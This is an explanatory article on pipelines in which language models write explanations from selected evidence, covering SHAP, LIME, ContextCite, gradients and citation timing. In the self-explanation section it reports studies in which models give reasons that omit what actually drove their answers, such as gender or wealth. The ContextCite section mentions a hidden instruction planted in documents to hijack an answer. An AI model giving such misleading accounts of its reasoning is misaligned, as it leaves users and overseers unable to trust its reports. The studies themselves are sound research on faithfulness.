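# Explanations that language models write from selected evidence: how they are produced and how faithful they are

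## What is a retrieve-then-explain pipeline, and what would make its output faithful?

A retrieve-then-explain pipeline explains an automated decision in two steps. An attribution step first selects the parts of the input that support or caused the decision, and a large language model then writes an explanation from them. The *explained model* is the model that made the decision, the *writer model* is the language model that writes the explanation, and the *evidence* is whatever the attribution step passes to the writer model.

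People build these systems because many accurate decision models are too complicated to read directly, and the usual remedy, a list of importance scores, means little to a reader without statistical training. There is legal pressure too. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens note in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses and gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role in such decisions about them.

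### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan and the bank's risk model refuses it. A scoring method estimates how far each item on the application moved the model's estimate of risk, and returns the three largest effects:

| Feature | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.14 (toward refusal) |
| Account balance | low | +0.09 (toward refusal) |
| Credit history | "critical" | −0.05 (toward approval) |

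A language model receives this table and writes a paragraph. A good paragraph would tell the applicant that the four-year term was the main obstacle, that the low balance also hurt the application, and that the credit history helped a little.

The last row is correct, though it looks like a typing error. The invented applicant is based on a real one in German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications from the 1970s. Van den Bulck and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the explanation for the real applicant. More than 40 percent of the borrowers whom the risk model approved had the same "critical" label, and the label counted in the applicant's favor, even though the word sounds negative. The generated text reported this correctly.

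Answering questions from documents follows the same pattern. When someone asks for the capital of Germany, a search step picks a few passages from a large collection, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. The answer corresponds to the bank's refusal, and the passages correspond to its table of scores.

### The two stages in notation

Both cases fit a notation that Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Saliency Map Verbalization* for turning word-importance scores into sentences:

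S = e(W, m)

text = v(W, S)

W is the input and m is the model being explained. The explainer e, which is the attribution step, turns W and m into scores S, and the writer v turns W and S into prose. In the loan case, W is the application and e is typically SHAP, a method that scores a feature by its average effect on the prediction over all combinations of the other features. In the document case, W is the question and the collection, and S marks which passages to use.

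The explained model m appears in the first line but not the second. Unless the writer is also the explained model, its only access to m is through S, so anything true it writes about m's decision either came from S or was a lucky guess.

In document systems, m can also be missing from the first line. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) separates systems that retrieve sources before generating text from systems that generate an answer and then look for sources. When retrieval comes first, the search step chooses passages before any answer exists, based on a prediction of what will be useful. Finding out what the model then used takes a further step.

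### Two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful to the evidence* when every claim in it follows from S and reports S correctly. In the loan example, it must give the right values, directions and order of importance. In the documents example, each sentence must follow from the passage it points to. An explanation is *faithful to the decision* when the causes it gives are those that produced the explained model's output. Feldhus and colleagues call the match between text and scores "explainer-faithfulness", and they treat whether e describes m well as a separate question, outside the writing step. A writer breaks explainer-faithfulness by, for example, quoting a word that does not occur in the input or reading a minus sign as a plus.

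In the loan example, the text can be faithful to the evidence but not to the decision if it repeats the table exactly but the bank computed the table from the wrong model. This is a realistic mistake when a system combines several models. The credit system that Pratama and Tseng (2026) built for *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* blends five, and they scored the whole blend because scores from one component would describe a model that does not make the decision. A bank that scored only one component could send the applicant an accurate account of the table even though the refusal actually depended on something else, such as a short time in the current job.

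An explanation can also contradict its evidence and still be true, if two errors cancel. Suppose the "critical" history did count against the applicant in the risk model, but the scoring method got the sign wrong. A writer that ignores the minus sign because "critical" sounds bad would then describe the decision correctly by luck. Together, the two cases show that agreement with the table is neither necessary nor sufficient for a true account of the refusal.

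A bank can avoid scoring the wrong model, but it is harder to know what to do when respectable scoring methods disagree about the right one. Pratama and Tseng describe an attribution as "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". They scored their system with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but agreed only loosely on the order, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could have been due to chance. If the lists differ like that for one applicant, two writers could each report their own list perfectly and still give the applicant different main reasons.

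Faithfulness to the decision is probably best treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information, which guarantees that it will be wrong for some inputs. They suggest that researchers ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or range of inputs. Faithfulness to the evidence is easier to check, because the evidence is a short list that anyone can compare with the explanation.

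Authors use "faithful" both for an explanation's relation to the evidence and for its relation to the decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the SHAP table as the ground truth, so a narrative they call "faithful" is faithful to the evidence but may not be faithful to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for faithfulness to the decision. So do Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) in *Walk the Talk?*, who define faithfulness by the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that actually were. In work on citations, "answer faithfulness" often means only that the cited document supports the statement, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

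### Plausibility

An explanation is *plausible* when it convinces a human reader. Plausibility is a third property, independent of the other two. For example, "Your critical credit history counted against you" is more plausible than the true explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood", one that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores. This was the most frequent kind of error in their study.

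Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore tests only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They also warn that a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations favors plausibility and is not guaranteed to be faithful. The writer in a pipeline is in much the same position, since it learned from human text what explanations sound like, but the pipeline also supplies a piece of evidence against which the writer's explanation can be checked.

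Selected evidence can be plausible without being faithful, even before an explanation is written from it. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared attribution methods on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The methods that agreed best with human highlighting were not the most faithful to the models.

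*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) treats truthfulness as separate from faithfulness, and notes that a faithful and convincing explanation can still be false. If the risk model penalizes four-year loans even though they are no riskier than short ones, the model is wrong, but an explanation that reports the penalty is still faithful to its decision.

### What the writer model receives

Systems that produce very similar paragraphs can differ a good deal in what the writer had to work from.

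In some pipelines, the model that writes the explanation sees only the selected parts of the source. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, ranked the parts of each passage by their influence on the answer, and gave the top-ranked parts to GPT-4o-mini along with the question and answer. They told it to combine the parts into one concise sentence and add nothing, so the attribution method determines the content and GPT-4o-mini chooses only the wording. *MegaMem* (2026), a document system, similarly gives its answering model only the selected passages as context. Any other fact in the output of such a system has to come from the model's training.

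In other pipelines, the language model receives the full input as well as the selected evidence. This is useful for loans because an applicant can't tell from a score of +0.14 for "48 months" whether 48 months is long. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore supply the top three scores along with the whole application, the averages among accepted applicants, the risk estimate and the threshold for refusal. Pratama and Tseng also pass on the raw profile. For documents, the prompted version of Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues' *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) similarly keeps the selected spans highlighted inside the surrounding text.

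The drawback is that the writer now has material with no score. In the German case, the extra input usefully let the writer compare the 48 months with an average of about 18 among approved applicants. But the writer also suggested borrowing less, because the 5,096 Deutschmarks requested were nearly double the approved average. Van den Bulck and colleagues rate this text as fully faithful by their measures, because every value, direction and rank it gives for the three features is right. However, the loan amount was not one of those features, and nothing in the evidence shows that it mattered to the refusal.

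In some systems, the model that writes the explanation is also the model being explained. When it explains its own answer without a separate attribution step, the result is a *self-explanation*. The evidence so far suggests that models cannot directly observe how they reached their answers. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models' own reports of how financial features affected their classifications with SHAP values for the same models. The models sometimes reported that a feature had a positive effect when its SHAP values were strongly negative, apparently because they relied on what the feature's name suggested.

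Newer models do not do much better on a related task. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) put a user's suggested answer next to a question and asked eleven frontier models to state what their answer had relied on. Nine of the eleven acknowledged the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer. On a measure that counts missed influences and false acknowledgments equally, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

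This last design can overlap with the others. In *MegaMem*, the same model answers and writes the explanation, and it receives only the selected passages. This keeps unselected documents from influencing the answer, but what the model learned in training can still influence it.

### Evidence that supports and evidence that caused

Because of that leftover influence, a passage can support an answer without having helped produce it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source *corroborative* if it backs up the output and *contributive* if it influenced the model to produce it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the same terms in *ContextCite* to passages in a prompt, and observe that a passage the model misreads can influence the answer without supporting it. For example, if a passage records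 that a museum closed in 1998 and reopened in 2004, and the model answers that the museum was founded in 2004, a search for support finds nothing, but a search for causes finds the misread sentence, which is what a person correcting the error would want.

In the opposite case, which is harder to detect, the cited document supports the answer but did not affect it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about Germany's capital, where one document states that the capital is Berlin and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model may take the answer from the first document and cite it. Or it may produce "Berlin" from memory and then cite the first document because it agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*. The answer and citation are the same either way. They therefore define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal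 effect on it.

Many systems check only whether the evidence supports the answer. After *MegaMem* has finalized its answer, a separate module cuts the list of reported documents to those that directly support the claims, from an average of 5.00 to 2.31, with no change in answer quality. The shorter list is easier to check, but the model also received the discarded documents, and the module's test for support cannot rule out that one of them influenced the answer.

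Researchers usually look for the causes of a response by removing part of the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove passages and measure how much less probable the original response becomes. Zhou and colleagues rerun the question four times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one rerun does, and as not influential if three or more reruns still match. They caution that this measures dependence, not what went on inside the model, so a passage that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

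The loan raises the same difficulty. If the long term and the low balance were each enough for a refusal, removing either one would leave the decision unchanged, so a test that removes one feature at a time would show no effect from either. The word "cause" also needs care. In the German case, the model put the risk at 70 percent against a threshold of 25, and the text called the loan's length the strongest driver of the denial. That claim is about what raised the estimate. The three scores don't show whether an 18-month loan would have brought the applicant under the threshold.

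## Why select the evidence before writing the explanation?

When a model is asked for its reasons, it often leaves out what changed its answer, and a reader can't detect the omission from the explanation alone. Asking is still the obvious alternative to a pipeline, because it takes only one extra sentence in the prompt and usually produces something readable.

### What self-explanations leave out

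Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about character and skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85 percent of trials, age in 62 percent, and gender in none. The researchers then swapped only the genders. If skills and age had determined the choice, GPT-3.5 should have kept choosing the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

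Their method turns this kind of swap into a measurement. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for every concept. The *causal effect* is how far the answers shift when the concept changes:

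CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Here x is the question, C is the concept, c′ runs over its alternative values, and Y is the model's answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts, so a model scores near 1 if it mentions influential concepts often and the others rarely. A single question has only a few concepts, which makes its correlation noisy, so a statistical model pools information across the dataset.

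They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions that probe for social bias, and on 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The brackets give 90 percent credible intervals.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
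| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but individual questions are more informative. In one BBQ question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, because both men's actions were open to interpretation. Its explanations cited the men's tasks every time, although changing the tasks hardly affected its answers (0.03). They never cited the men's wealth, which had by far the largest effect (0.64). Without the mention of wealth, GPT-4o often named the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity,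 and that its explanations do not reveal this.

The same problem appears in medical cases, where no social bias is involved. One case describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks about her long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned her mental status on arrival, the concept with the largest effect (0.32), but nearly always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10), which had smaller effects.

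In both sets of experiments, the models reasoned step by step before answering, so writing the reasons first does not ensure that they are the real reasons for the answer. It also differs from having a separate step choose the evidence.

Newer models also have this problem. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, applied a modified version of the measure to 100 BBQ questions. Two Qwen3.5 models scored 0.78 and 0.73, and a Gemma 4 model scored 0.62. They also separate *incomplete* explanations, which omit something influential, from *unsound* ones, which cite something that had no influence. For the larger Qwen model, they counted 12 omitted concepts and 25 unsound ones. Unsound reasons were also common in the medical study *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), where only 19.2 percent of the symptoms that models cited had driven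 the answer.

Self-explanations can still help predict how a model will answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, which is about 35 percent of the possible improvement. Across all 18 models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent. These results are more encouraging than the near-chance results of Zhou and colleagues, who asked models to report a particular influence on a particular answer.

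Between about 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

One result from the same experiments counts against having a different model write the explanation. A model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior slightly more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some information about their own reasons that other models lack. But the other models had no attribution scores to work from, so the comparison doesn't show how well a pipeline that supplies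 those scores would have done.

### What choosing the evidence first could achieve

Choosing the evidence first could limit what the writer says. If a writer received a table with 0.64 for wealth and 0.03 for the bake-sale tasks, an explanation based on the tasks would visibly contradict the table. Slobodkin and colleagues apply the same idea to documents in *Attribute First, then Generate*, where selected spans determine what the text is about.

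An instruction to use only the selected evidence is a weak limit, because the model still has everything it learned in training. Software can enforce part of the limit. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation system, one version of which lets the model write a quotation only with words that continue a passage in the source. The system does not constrain the claim before the quotation in this way, so the claim can still go beyond what the passage supports.

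A separate selection step can also use a program to copy the passages, so that the evidence contains no invented quotations. This matters more for long documents. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked models to quote their own evidence. GPT-4 failed to return a valid quotation for at most 2 percent of items on three datasets. On two datasets with long documents, for which they used GPT-4 Turbo, the failure rates were 15 and 40 percent.

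Selected evidence also gives the reader something short to check. Elbakian and Carton give an invented example in which a moderation model removes a comment for a personal attack. The free-text explanation is that the comment contains an insulting word, which sounds like a good reason. The extracted evidence is the sentence itself, which uses the word as slang for "very" in an enthusiastic review of a restaurant's barbecue. Anyone who reads it can see that the decision was wrong.

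This benefit disappears if nobody reads the evidence. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents a tool for inspecting the sources of AI answers. In its user study, people with the tool correctly answered 51.3 percent of questions about the cited evidence, compared with 17.3 percent for people with a baseline interface. The test somewhat favored the tool because the researchers used it to pick the evidence items. Still, the low baseline score suggests that citations alone don't get people to take in much of the evidence.

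Separating selection from writing should make it possible to find out which step went wrong. If a loan explanation is false, the bank can compare the text with the table and the table with the model. Elbakian and Carton did something similar for wrong decisions. They checked whether the model had found most of the evidence that people had marked, then gave it the marked evidence and asked again. On health claims, 40 of GPT-4's 55 errors occurred because the model missed evidence that it could interpret correctly once given it. On personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, in 46 of 77 errors the model had found the evidence but still answered wrongly, even when given the marked evidence. Better selection would help with the first kind of error but not the second.

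That diagnosis depends on a trustworthy reference for the evidence, which people's markings only partly provided here. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, GPT-4 missed much of the marked evidence in 50 cases. In 38 of them, it answered correctly with or without the marked passages, because other parts of the document were sufficient. A selection step can therefore look faulty when it has found a different passage that is also sufficient.

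The remaining argument, which applies most directly to the nursing example, is that something other than the model's own report can choose the evidence. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation of it. A test that swapped the applicants' genders would put gender at the top of the list even if GPT-3.5 never mentioned it. A writer could directly use the causal effects that Matton and colleagues calculated as evidence.

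If the selection method is wrong, however, the explanation repeats its mistake, and the SHAP and LIME lists in the previous section show how much two reasonable methods can differ. Document systems that only search for relevant passages don't get the benefit of selecting evidence first, because a search engine's estimate of usefulness, like the model's own account, doesn't measure causes.

### The possible orders

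A loan decision already exists before the system selects evidence to explain it, so the evidence can shape only the explanation. When a model answers a question about documents, the answer and the explanation are often the same text, so evidence selected beforehand can also shape the answer. Results about document systems therefore don't automatically apply to loans.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* sorts 126 approaches that use outside sources by the moment at which the evidence arrives:

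| When the evidence arrives | Share of approaches |
|---|---|
| The system retrieves it before writing | 58% |
| The user supplies it in the prompt | 20% |
| The system retrieves it while writing | 4% |
| The system retrieves it after writing | 18% |

In 78 percent of these approaches, the evidence is available before the writer starts. The proportions describe what researchers had published by February 2025, the date of the survey's literature search, and do not measure which order works best.

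The 78 percent also includes approaches that don't finish selecting evidence before they start writing. A typical system retrieves, say, ten passages and then writes the answer and its citations together, choosing the passage for each claim as it writes that claim. Another system could retrieve the same passages, write an answer without citations, and add the citations afterward. Both fall in the first row of the table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' *ContextCite* falls in the second row because the user supplies the passages, although it works out which of them mattered only after the answer is written.

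As *ContextCite* shows, selecting evidence after the answer is written is not a fault in itself, because a search for the answer's causes needs a finished answer, just as SHAP needs a finished loan decision. The risk is searching afterwards for sources that merely agree with the answer. Systems that retrieve first can also produce post-rationalized citations. In 10.7 percent of cases in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), such systems cited a passage whose only connection to the claim was four planted words.

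### The case for adding citations afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared methods that write citations along with the text and methods that add or check them in a second pass. They used four datasets and, for nearly all methods, the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Citation correctness* combines two things: how many of the citations are right and how many of the right citations are there. *Coverage* is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. These are the results for the most advanced method of each kind:

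| Dataset | With the text: correctness / coverage | Afterwards: correctness / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% / 37% | 42% / 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% / 65% | 12% / 78% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 27% / 97% | 26% / 99% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 94% / 27% | 77% / 74% |

They describe a trade-off: citations added after the text is written cover more, while citations written with the text are more precise. They recommend adding citations afterwards by default in high-stakes uses, and writing them with the text when individual claims need strict checking. The trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citations added afterwards score higher on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness is about equal. Human judges also preferred the methods that add citations afterwards. They rated 78 percent of those answers as properly supported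 and found invented citations in 37 percent, compared with 69 and 41 percent when citations were written with the text.

This is good evidence that reviewing a finished draft helps with finding sources. Anyone who argues for choosing evidence first has to accept that adding citations afterwards is reasonable when the purpose is to let a lawyer or doctor verify an answer.

Some of the figures need caution. On ALCE, the simplest second-pass method, which uses no retrieval, scored 88 percent for correctness, while the advanced method scored 42 percent. Saxena and colleagues don't explain why the simplest method did so much better. On FEVER, the method with 27 percent coverage had 88 percent recall of the reference citations, even though they define coverage and recall in almost the same words. Without an explanation for that gap, it is hard to know what the coverage column adds.

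More importantly for a pipeline, the comparison varies when the system writes the citation, not when it selects the evidence. For both simultaneous and second-pass citations, the retrieval-based runs search for passages before prompting the model. The closest test of early selection is the effect of adding that search. On ALCE, where the model already had the numbered source sentences, adding a search and reranking step raised the correctness of simultaneous citations from 13 to 32 percent, but lowered that of second-pass citations from the puzzling 88 percent to 34. These scores measure agreement with reference citations, not whether the cited sentences influenced the answer.

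Yeginbergen and colleagues also report gains from a "posthoc" method, but it repairs quotations that the model has already chosen. The model writes each claim with a quotation, and if the quotation is slightly off, software replaces it with the closest match in the cited document. On one dataset this raised the overlap with the reference evidence from 12.8 to 61.9 for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma 3 on biomedical questions the overlap fell from 28.8 to 20.9. They also tested a simpler method that writes the whole answer and then searches for matching sentences. It had the best overlap on the first dataset, 75.1, but its evidence was the least similar in meaning to the claims it accompanied.

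### Explaining before or after the decision

Elbakian and Carton tested order more directly, with 300 items from each of five datasets. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote evidence either before or after giving a label. Gemini showed no significant difference, but GPT-4 was significantly more accurate on three of the five datasets when it gave the label first. On health claims, for instance, it scored 83.5 percent with the label first and 78.3 percent with the evidence first. Elbakian and Carton still summarize their results as showing that the order does not matter.

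So making the model find its evidence first did not generally improve its label scores and sometimes lowered them slightly. This counts against one version of the argument, that a model decides better if it has to collect its evidence beforehand. But the scores only measure whether the label was right, and a model can give the right label while quoting evidence that played no part in it. Elbakian and Carton themselves say that evidence obtained by prompting is not faithful in the sense of having played a part in the decision. Their setup also had no separate attribution step or writer, since one model did everything in a single response.

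In another condition, which is closer to a pipeline, they gave the model only the passages that people had marked as evidence. Compared with ordinary prompting, both models became more accurate on four of the five datasets and less accurate on the fifth, a reading test whose questions draw on several sentences. For GPT-4 on personal attacks, accuracy rose from 77.7 to 91.7 percent. Part of this gain is probably an artifact, because people had marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack, so the model could infer the label when nothing was marked. The people who chose the evidence also knew the correct label, which an automatic selection step can't count on knowing.

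### A comparison of the explanations themselves

The most direct comparison so far gives the pipeline a mixed result. Hong and Roth tested how well explanations helped GPT-5-mini predict three small models' answers to new questions about the same passage. These are the gains in percentage points of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Top-ranked sentence in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
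| Top-ranked evidence reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Selecting the evidence separately worked clearly better than asking the model to justify its answer afterwards when the system quoted the evidence in a template, but slightly worse when a language model reworded it. This is a problem for retrieve-then-explain systems, because the rewording is what they add to a list of evidence.

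The model's own reasoning did best, but a good part of that gain had little to do with that model in particular. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that helped predict any of the models' answers.

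## How is the evidence selected, and how accurate is the selection?

The selection methods that use the least compute never run the model being explained, while those that use the most run it a thousand times for a single answer. The methods also measure different things, so two of them can both work as designed and still select different evidence.

### Similarity search

Many document systems select passages by similarity. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does the same with the question and ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

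similarity(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Software can also compare the passages with a finished answer. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that popular toolkits for building document systems offer citations made this way.

The similarity formula doesn't include the explained model, which is one reason citations may not reflect what the model used. Some systems replace the similarity score with an entailment test, which automatically checks whether one text follows from another. This is a better test of support, but it doesn't involve the explained model either.

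### Removing parts of the input

The simplest removal method, *leave-one-out*, takes out each sentence s in turn:

score(s) = log p(answer | all sentences) − log p(answer | all sentences except s)

The model computes how probable the original answer would have been without sentence s, but does not write a new answer. This takes one run per sentence, which is slow for long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers faster approximations that lose some accuracy, such as using a smaller stand-in model to discard unpromising sentences.

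*ContextCite*, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many sentences at once:

1. Split the documents into sentences and draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability p of the original answer.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but this quantity has no limits, so a linear formula fits it better.
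4. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … to the results, where vᵢ is 1 if the subset includes sentence i and 0 if not.
5. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero. It needs few runs because usually only a handful of sentences matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. *ContextCite* needed 32 runs to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

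Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on question answering and news summaries with two small models. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. In the other, they checked how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity, gradients and attention. Both tests favor it somewhat, because they are based on removing text and it learns its scores the same way.

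Another experiment avoids this problem. The documents contained a hidden instruction that hijacked the model's answer, so the cause was known in advance. *ContextCite* ranked this instruction first more than 95 percent of the time. But such an instruction has an unusually strong effect, so it is probably easier to find than a sentence whose small effect is just enough to change the answer.

### SHAP values

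SHAP also works by removal, and two features are enough to show how its averaging works. Suppose a risk model uses only A and B:

| What the model knows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| A only | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the model learns A first, A raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of 0.20. If it learns A after B, A raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.70, a change of 0.30. The SHAP value is the average over the two orders:

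SHAP(A) = ½ (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25

SHAP(B) = ½ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15

The two values sum to 0.40, which equals the change from 0.30 to 0.70. Leave-one-out would give A 0.30 and B 0.20, for a total of 0.50. This total is 0.10 too high because A and B together add 0.10 beyond their separate effects, and leave-one-out counts that 0.10 twice, while SHAP splits it between them.

With n features, the formula is

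φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's estimate from the features in S alone. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

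Most risk models can't accept an application with blank fields, so "knowing only A" needs a definition. SHAP software typically fills the gaps with values from a reference sample of other applicants and averages the results, so the scores depend on the sample. A 48-month term can score high if most loans in the sample are shorter, but it would score zero if they all ran for 48 months.

### When one sentence is enough

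Suppose two sentences in a document each state that a museum opened in 1998, and the probability that the model answers correctly is 0 with neither sentence and 1 with either or both. Removing just one sentence changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, just as it would miss two loan features that were each enough for a refusal. The Shapley average, the calculation behind SHAP, averages each sentence's contribution over the orders in which the sentences can be added. The first one added raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets ½.

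The equal split doesn't show whether the model needs both sentences or only one, and a writer model would need that information. Suppose instead that one sentence gives the founder's birth year as 1950 and the other says that the museum opened when the founder was 48. The model now needs both, so whichever sentence comes second gets all the credit, and each sentence's average is again ½.

| | Either sentence is enough | The model needs both |
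|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley average | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley scores alone don't give the writer enough information to choose between "either of these" and "both of these together". Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, but when either sentence is enough, both score zero, as two irrelevant sentences would.

### Gradients and relevance propagation

If the explained model is a neural network whose internals are accessible, gradients can replace most of the repeated runs. The gradient ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output f changes when the input xⱼ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every input. For text, the inputs are the numbers that represent each word inside the model, and a word's score combines the gradients of its numbers.

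Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed, rather than if it changed very slightly. The two effects can differ completely. For example, if an output rises in step with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would remove the whole effect.

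*Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by starting from a baseline b, such as an average input, and moving gradually to the actual input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the way from b to x)

In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. The average is ⅓, so the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is the full effect.

Relevance propagation works backward from the output score. It divides the score among the units of the last layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received signals of strength 3 and 1 from two units, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.2 to the second. The scores are easy to read as shares of a total, but the method's designers chose the rule for dividing them, and the procedure doesn't check what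 happens when an input changes.

### Signals inside the model

A language model's own attention weights can also be used to estimate attribution. As the model writes each word, its *attention heads* assign weights to the earlier words, which determine how much information the heads draw from each. Averaging these weights over all heads gives a score for each sentence with little computation. In the *ContextCite* experiments, this average performed nearly as well as *ContextCite* on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

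One likely reason is that heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a football report from which Phi-3.5-mini listed the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. One head put high weights on the numbers 27, 21 and 25, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head h:

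score(s) = Σ over h of θₕ × (attention from head h to sentence s)

AT2 learns the coefficients θₕ from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one run, and the scores predict the effect of removals about as well as *ContextCite*-style fitting with many runs. The coefficients also worked on tasks that were not in the training examples. But they are specific to the model being explained, and because AT2 learns from removals, any flaw in removals as a measure of influence also affects its scores.

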